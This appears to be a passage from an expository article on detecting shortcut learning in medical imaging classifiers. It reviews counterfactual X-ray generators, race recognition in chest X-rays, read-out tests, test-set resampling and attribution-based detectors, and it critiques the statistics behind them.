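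The usual method treats an image as x = g(a, u), where g is the generator, a is a recorded attribute, such as the scanner, and u is everything else, including the anatomy. Investigators infer u from the real image and its recorded scanner, replace a with another scanner a′, and compute x′ = g(a′, u). They then compare the diagnostic model's scores for x and x′, as with the marked and unmarked moles.

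In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) checked such images against real ones. They trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from one of two manufacturers, Philips and IDC, then measured how performance changed on real images from the other manufacturer and on generated versions of the original images. The two changes had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for sharpening, the best simple edit. For classifiers of breast density on mammograms, the correlation was 0.69. In 96% of those cases, performance changed in the same direction on generated images as on real ones, but the change was smaller.

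The correlation of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks. Real performance fell on Philips images and rose on IDC images, and the generated images predicted this direction correctly every time, which alone produces a high correlation. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order, was only 0.49. Each scanner change was tested with nine classifiers, so 81 of the 153 pairs compare a fall with a rise. If the predictions ordered all of those pairs correctly and the rest at random, τ would be 81/153 = 0.53. The chest X-ray results are therefore good evidence that the method can predict which change of scanner reduces performance, but not that it can predict which classifier a given change will harm most.

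Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, tested whether generated images can expose a planted shortcut. They selected NIH images so that the X-ray view predicted fluid around the lungs, varied the strength of this link across ten levels, and trained classifiers at each level. At the weakest level, fluid was present in 9.9% of front-to-back images and 17.9% of back-to-front ones. At the strongest, the shares were 0.6% and 81.0%.

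When the generator switched the view, 11% of predictions changed at the weakest level of bias and 47% at the strongest. As a control, the team made ordinary edits, such as small shifts and changes of brightness, and their effect did not grow with the bias. AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, and a developer might have attributed the lower values to a mediocre model. In another experiment, the team added view-switched images to the training data, and the share of changed predictions at the strongest level fell from 59% to 12%, even though a separately trained generator produced the test images.

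### When the generator changes the disease too

A generator learns what each scanner or view looks like from the same confounded archives used to train the diagnostic models. If portable images mostly show very ill patients, it may learn signs of severe illness as part of how a portable image looks. Switching a healthy patient's X-ray to "portable" could then add faint signs of disease. A diagnostic model that doesn't use the shortcut would correctly raise its score in response to those signs, and the test would give a false positive.

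This could have happened in the study by Stammel and colleagues. In their test set, 6.1% of the images from one manufacturer showed pneumonia, compared with 2.0% from the other. Their generator received the scanner and the patient's sex but not the diagnosis, so it had no label to help it separate pneumonia from the look of the scanner. The difference in pneumonia rates is small, so any effect is probably small too.

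Giving the generator the diagnosis does not fully solve the problem. Xing and colleagues gave their generator the label for fluid, but when it switched the view, a separate classifier found the original fluid status in only 73% of images. That classifier makes mistakes too, but it found the original status in 83% of images when the generator changed the patient's age instead. Some of the changed predictions in the shortcut test may therefore have been correct responses to altered fluid. This is unlikely to explain the rise from 11% to 47%, because the same generator made the edits at every level and only the classifiers' training differed. Comparing models on the same kind of edit is more reliable than interpreting one model's percentage on its own.

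The choice of classifier used to evaluate the edits is a further source of uncertainty. When Xing and colleagues used their generator to add or remove fluid, its success rate on the same images ranged from 32% to 47% across six public classifiers.

Human readers can catch some unwanted changes. A radiologist and a radiology resident reviewed 800 X-rays edited by *RoentMod*, the software that adds signs of a chosen disease, and found 93% realistic. But an unrequested enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of the edits for most other conditions. This weakens the earlier finding that diagnostic models raised their scores for diseases the software had not been told to add, because some of those diseases may really have been in the edited images. The developers also warn that these images may contain changes too subtle for a reader to see.

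Better generators reduce the side effects. Many generators use guidance, a technique that strengthens the requested change. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) shows that standard guidance also alters other attributes. When it was used to edit a finding on a chest X-ray, the patient's apparent sex and race shifted too. The paper's method suppresses these shifts and changes the finding at least as effectively as standard guidance.

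No one can fully verify the result for a chest X-ray. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) points out that researchers know the true causal effects for artificial images of digits but not for real X-rays, where they have to rely on indirect measures. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out unobserved confounding, which photographing the same mole twice avoids. A better check is possible in pathology, where researchers could compare a generated change of scanner with a real second scan of the same slide.

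## Race in chest X-rays: information a model holds and information it uses

A diagnostic model could come to rely on a patient's race, because race is associated with disease, with access to care and with how staff take images. Race is much harder to define than a surgical pen mark. A doctor can draw a pen mark beside a mole without altering the mole, but nobody can change a patient's race in an X-ray while keeping everything else the same.

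Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They treat race as a social, political and legal construct that combines how people identify themselves with how others see them, distinct from genetic ancestry. On chest X-rays, the AUCs ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 on new images from the same source and from 0.91 to 0.98 on images from other sources. Networks could also predict race from chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck. Radiologists perform no better than chance at this task, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

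To find out what the networks were using, the team tried to predict race without images. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, disease labels gave at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave 0.65. These records therefore explain little of the networks' success. The traits themselves could explain more, because an X-ray shows where the fat is, whereas body mass index is a single number. Disease may also have played a role, because a network trained on data with the same distribution of diseases in each group reached an AUC of only 0.75, although it may also have had fewer images to learn from.

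The networks still predicted race well after a filter had removed everything except fine detail, although the radiologists on the team could not tell that the filtered images were X-rays. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. They also did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. Gichoya and colleagues could not trace the signal to any part of the image, any level of detail or any recorded trait.

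### Acquisition settings as part of the explanation

Networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location could still recognize race. For two of the datasets, the team presumed that the hospitals had imaged all patients in the same way regardless of race. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) gives reason to doubt that. It found that acquisition settings influence the recognition of race, and that mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines underdiagnosis as falsely claiming that a patient is healthy.

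The two findings are compatible. One machine can produce images with different views, settings and body positions, so a test within one machine does not hold acquisition constant, just as stratifying by hospital did not remove differences between Mount Sinai's departments. Acquisition settings can also influence the signal without accounting for all of it.

*RadDiff* (2026) attributes race recognition largely to non-biological confounders. It describes a system that compares two sets of X-rays and puts the differences into words. Its developers trained a network on 15,000 X-rays, a third each from White, Asian and Black patients. They then compared the X-rays that the network had most confidently classified as White with those it had most confidently classified as Asian. This comparison can suggest which acquisition differences accompany race, but it does not show which differences the network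 used, and it is weak evidence that biology plays no part.

The signal may well combine features of the patient with features of the image acquisition, and a single prediction of race can draw on both. In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that race classifiers responded most to fat under the skin and to artefacts from the acquisition. The classifiers remained accurate after the researchers had removed the heart from the images.

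### A test that every network passes

A network trained to predict race, like the bean network, is not evidence of what a diagnostic model uses. To examine disease models, Gichoya and colleagues kept a trained model's features fixed and fitted a new final layer to predict race from them. The new layer could predict race even where race and disease were poorly correlated. They concluded that models "appear to make use of this capability", but noted that their study did not establish any new differences in performance between racial groups.

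Glocker and colleagues repeated this read-out test on several networks, including two that had never seen a medical image. On CheXpert, the AUCs for telling each group from the others were:

| What the network had learned from | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| X-rays of White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
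| Nothing (random parameters) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The features of a network trained on everyday photographs predict race from chest X-rays about as well as a diagnostic model's features do, although that network cannot have learned to use race in diagnosis. Even random arithmetic on the pixels preserves some information about race. Glocker and colleagues compare predicting race from a model's features to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity. If the prediction fails, the model is not using race, but a positive result is inconclusive.

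A model with two features shows how it can encode an attribute perfectly and not use it. Let D be 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for the others, let A be 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and suppose the features are

z₁ = D + A and z₂ = D − A.

Suppose a model computes two features, D + A and D − A, where D represents the disease and A represents the patient's group. Both features vary with the group, but the model's final layer adds them to get 2D, so the diagnosis doesn't depend on A. The read-out test fits a new layer to the same features, and that layer can still identify the group by subtracting them to get 2A.

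### Balancing the groups in the test set

If a model uses race, its errors will probably differ between racial groups. But errors can also differ because the groups in a test set usually differ in age and health. In CheXpert, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than those in the other groups, and 33% of their images showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 41% of White patients' images.

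Glocker and colleagues studied models that predict whether an X-ray has "no finding". They set the threshold so that the models wrongly cleared 20% of the X-rays that did have a finding. Among Black patients, the share was 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR. When the team resampled the test images so that the racial groups had equal sizes and similar ages and disease rates, the shares for Black patients fell to 20% and 21%.

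This method is closely related to what epidemiologists call standardisation. Suppose a model wrongly clears 30% of ill patients under 50 and 15% of older ones, whatever their race. If half of the ill Black patients are under 50, the model clears 22.5% of them. If a third of the ill White patients are under 50, it clears 20% of them. Weighting both groups to the same age distribution removes the difference.

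In this example, age explains the disparity, but the model would still miss a larger share of ill Black patients at that hospital. Resampling helps to find the cause of a disparity, and the original test set shows how large it is in practice.

The researchers also tested each model on the other dataset and found much the same differences between groups. They take this as a sign that the differences came from the make-up of the test sets rather than from the models. That is plausible, though both training sets could have contained the same bias.

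Resampling did not remove the racial difference in detecting fluid around the lungs. In CheXpert, the model detected 71% of cases in Black patients and 77% in White patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% afterwards. False alarms were also rarer among Black patients after resampling (18% against 21%), so part of the difference comes from generally lower scores for Black patients. But the AUC was also lower for Black patients, at 0.85 compared with 0.87.

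To see whether race was involved, the team applied principal component analysis to the model's features. The first component separated diseased from healthy images and showed little difference between races. The team also trained a second network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its first component mainly separated the sexes, its second separated diseased from healthy images, and its third and fourth separated the races. The overlap between races along the disease component is more useful evidence than the appearance of disease and race on different components, which proves little by itself because principal components are always at right angles to each other.

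The scores for fluid still differed between Black and White patients in the balanced test set (p = 0.00025). Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the models used race, but they say they could have missed a weak effect. The difference could also come from severity, which the resampling did not balance, or from errors in the labels.

The result may not hold for other models. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* reports a similar inspection of a chest X-ray foundation model, whose features differed more by sex and race than those of a model trained on CheXpert.

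### Changing how much the model encodes

Brown and colleagues modified the model instead of the test set. They added a second output to a diagnostic network to predict the patient's age from the same features as the diagnosis. During training, they used the error in predicted age to push the network to encode more information about age, or reversed the error's sign to push it to encode less. They trained 125 models for each experiment, using 25 settings with five random starting points each.

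The read-out test measured how strongly each of the 125 models encoded age. On NIH chest X-rays, a network trained only to predict age was off by 6.4 years on average, and guessing the average age for every patient was off by 13.6 years. The models' errors covered most of the range between these two figures.

To measure fairness, they estimated how sensitivity and the false alarm rate changed with age, and averaged the size of the two slopes into a single number s. Over a difference of Δa years, performance changes by a factor of about

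e^(s × Δa).

An s of 0.02 means a change of about 22% per decade of life. If a model uses age as a shortcut, s should fall as the model encodes less about age and the read-out's error rises, so the rank correlation between s and that error should be negative.

The researchers tried this with three training sets for detecting fluid around the lungs: the original data, a balanced version, and a version with a stronger link between age and disease.

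| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without fluid | Rank correlation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | close to 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 | <0.0001 |

The correlation strengthens as age becomes a better predictor of the disease. This dose-response pattern, which Zech and colleagues also found for hospitals, is good evidence that the method detects what it is meant to.

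For race, the team trained models on CheXpert to detect an enlarged heart in patients recorded as Black or White. Unfairness rose with the amount of information about race that the models held (correlation 0.47, p < 0.001). Some of the models were fairer than the standard one and just as accurate. This is stronger evidence that models use information about race than showing that race can be read out of them, because the researchers varied the amount of information and the errors changed with it.

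However, training a network to encode less information about age may also make it encode less about signs of disease that become more common with age, and that loss could itself change fairness. Brown and colleagues say that the test detects a shortcut without measuring its strength, and the p-value depends partly on how many models the researchers train. Because it requires retraining, a hospital that buys a finished model cannot run the test without the developer's help.

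*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* claims more broadly that encoding demographic attributes "leads to fairness gaps". It found information about age, race and sex in the features of models for chest X-rays, eye photographs and skin images. Brown and colleagues' results support only the narrower claim that more encoding was associated with more unfairness within one biased training set, but not across training sets.

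Whether a model uses the attribute depends on whether doing so improves its predictions on the training data. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* describes networks trained to detect heart failure on data in which it was much more common in older patients. On test data without this link, the AUC was 0.66. When the researchers instead took features from a network trained on balanced pneumonia data, and used the skewed data only to fit the final layer, the AUC was 0.84. The study had only 1,296 patients and the confidence intervals overlap slightly, but the direction of the difference is consistent with the other findings.

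### The same data from different causes

Even a model that clearly uses race or age may be right to do so. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, distinguish three ways in which an attribute can become linked to a disease label:

- The disease may be more common in one group. Age is a real risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, and a model should take it into account. But if some racial groups have less access to a dermatologist, skin cancer can be more or less common among the patients who reach the clinic than in the group as a whole.
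- The disease may look different. Breast cancer appears differently in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. In another example, regions refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease, so it looks different for reasons that have nothing to do with the patients' bodies.
- Doctors may label the groups by different standards, as when a past policy led them to underdiagnose one group.

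The data alone cannot show which links are legitimate. As a rule of thumb, Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether a link would still exist if the model were used in a setting without the bias.

Whether a model should use a difference in disease rates between groups depends on why the rates differ, which can't be determined from the labels alone. Suppose three hospitals each have a dataset that labels 20% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 as diseased. In the first, the disease really is half as common in group 2, and the model should take that into account. In the second, the disease is equally common in both groups, but doctors missed half of the cases in group 2. In the third, it is also equally common, but diseased members of group 2 were less than half as likely as healthy ones to enter the dataset.

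The right remedy differs by hospital. Training the model to ignore the group makes it worse at the first hospital. At the second, it leaves the wrong labels in the data, so someone has to read the images again. At the third, ignoring the group may help, as may weighting the patients if the selection probabilities are known. When the disease looks different for an unfair reason, Jones and colleagues doubt that any general remedy exists apart from collecting better data.

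With race, several of these links can operate at once, so an adjustment that corrects one can leave another in place or remove information that the model should use. Suppose that poor access to care brings Black patients to hospital later and sicker, so that more of them have portable X-rays. Stratifying by view would remove the effect of the portable machine, but also part of the effect of late diagnosis. If doctors also underdiagnosed some of these patients, the analysis would not reveal it with or without stratification.

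### Comparing weights and attribution maps

Several recent methods try to measure use without changing the training data or the images. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* compares the final layer that makes the diagnosis with one trained to predict an attribute from the same features. Each layer has a list of weights, w for the diagnosis and v for the attribute, and the method calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

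cos(w, v) = (w · v) / (|w| |v|).

In the two-feature example above, the weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. The actual method first restricts the weights to directions in which the features vary appreciably.

The method was tested on networks that recognise which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. The scanner could be predicted from the networks' features with an AUC of 0.91, but the cosines were close to 0. With a biased training set, in which most images of each body part came from one scanner, the cosines rose while accuracy stayed about the same, so the method detected a dependence that could not be seen from accuracy. In a separate model that predicts preterm birth, the weights aligned with cervical length, which is clinically relevant, and not with the scanner.

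A cosine near 0 does not guarantee that a score is independent of the attribute. Suppose a model has two features, z₁ = A + N and z₂ = N, where A is the attribute and N is the general haziness of the image. A layer that predicts A has weights (1, −1). A diagnostic layer with weights (1, 1) gives the score A + 2N. The cosine between the two sets of weights is 0, but the score still rises by 1 when A changes from 0 to 1. Comparing scores between groups with the same disease status, as in Spisak's partial test, would detect this dependence.

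*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* compares three models using their attribution maps, such as saliency maps, instead of their weights. The models are the one under investigation (T), one trained for the same disease on balanced data (B), and one trained to predict the attribute (S). The method divides each model's maps into regions, ranks the regions by importance and combines the ranks over the whole test set.

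If T relies on the attribute, its ranking should resemble that of S more than the disease alone would explain. The method measures this partly with partial correlations, whose standard form is

r(T, S given B) = (r_TS − r_TB × r_SB) / √[(1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²)].

If the correlations were 0.6 between T and S, 0.8 between T and B, and 0.5 between S and B (invented values), the result would be 0.38. Much of the apparent similarity between T and S would then come from regions that a balanced disease model also uses.

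The method's correlations rose and fell with the strength of the link in the training data, and dimming the regions it identified improved accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy. However, the medical experiments concerned sex, in chest X-rays and brain MRI. Race may be harder, because its signal is present in almost any ninth of an X-ray, which leaves the method little to localise. Two models can also use the same region for different reasons. The heart region helps to reveal an enlarged heart, but a network might also use it to estimate a patient's sex.

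### Where the detectors disagree

Cajas and colleagues use *SHORTKIT-ML* to look for agreement between detectors, which they consider more reliable than any single detector. They compared 13 detectors on features from CheXpert images. Six or seven reported a shortcut for race, depending on the network. Three of the 13 always raise false alarms. Of the other ten, three or four reported a shortcut in CheXpert, and two did in MIMIC-CXR.

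For every network, exactly the same detectors responded to age as to race. Cajas and colleagues attribute this to the yes/no thresholds, which hide differences in strength. Counting votes has a further weakness. Some detectors test for information in the features and others test for unequal performance, so a split vote may be the correct result for a model that encodes race without using it.

Kim and colleagues reached a different conclusion about race than Brown and colleagues did. They could predict whether a patient was Black or White from the features of six foundation models with an average AUC of 0.83, but removing the linear part of this information lowered the AUC for detecting disease by only 0.0015 on average. The strength of an attribute's association with a disease in the data predicted the drop in AUC much better than how well the features encoded the attribute.

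The two results conflict less than they appear to. Brown and colleagues trained whole networks to detect one condition and measured differences in error rates. Kim and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to fixed features and measured AUC, averaged over ten findings. If a model gives one group slightly lower scores, the error rates at a fixed threshold can change noticeably while the AUC hardly changes.

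Kim and colleagues also measured the gap in AUC between the best- and worst-scoring racial groups. Removing race from the features changed the gap only from 0.071 to 0.070, and removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, widened it to 0.079. So the gap did not depend on the linear use of race. Part of it may be noise, since chance alone would put some groups ahead of others. Averaged over findings, the four groups' AUCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767.

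The same question arises for CheXzero, a vision-language model. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that the model it studied encoded much more information about race than radiologists did, and that its performance differed more between groups than theirs. Kim and colleagues found that removing race lowered CheXzero's AUC by only 0.0013, although the gap between racial groups was 0.059. Both of the paper's findings can be right even if the encoded race information doesn't explain the differences in performance.

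### An exposure without a definition

Epidemiologists try to define an exposure precisely enough that everyone agrees what changing it would mean. Flu vaccination meets this standard, but body weight is a familiar problem case because diet, exercise and illness can all lower it, with very different effects on health. Race is harder still to define this way, and researchers do not even categorize it consistently. Gichoya and colleagues used three groups and left out Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them differently. Brown and colleagues used two groups, while Kim and colleagues used two for one analysis and four for another.

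Investigators don't have even an imperfect record of a learned feature without a name. They can calculate its value for every image and stratify the images by it, but a stratum such as "feature 212 above 0.4" has no meaning outside the network. If the developer retrains the network from a different starting point, feature 212 will probably respond to something else.

Information about race is also rarely confined to one feature. After Kim and colleagues removed the linear signal for race, a nonlinear classifier could still recover race with an AUC of 0.91. This makes a negative result hard to trust. If the model averages ten features that carry the same signal, switching off one changes the signal by only a tenth, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the model does not use the signal.

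There is also no single way to change such a feature in an image. An editor could reverse a race classifier's prediction by altering the brightness, the position of the body, the fat under the skin or the density of the bones. Suppose one such edit raises a pneumonia model's score by 0.15 and another lowers it by 0.05. Each figure measures the effect of one particular edit, not "the effect of race".

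Acquisition settings are easier to study because a program can change the brightness of an X-ray by a stated amount, and another team can repeat the change. Lotter's result matters partly because it links some of the unnamed signal to variables that investigators can define and adjust. For the rest of the signal, Gichoya and colleagues recommend auditing a model's performance by recorded race, sex and age, which investigators can do without a theory about which features carry the information. An audit can show that a model misses more disease in one group, but not whether the cause is access, labelling, acquisition or the disease itself.
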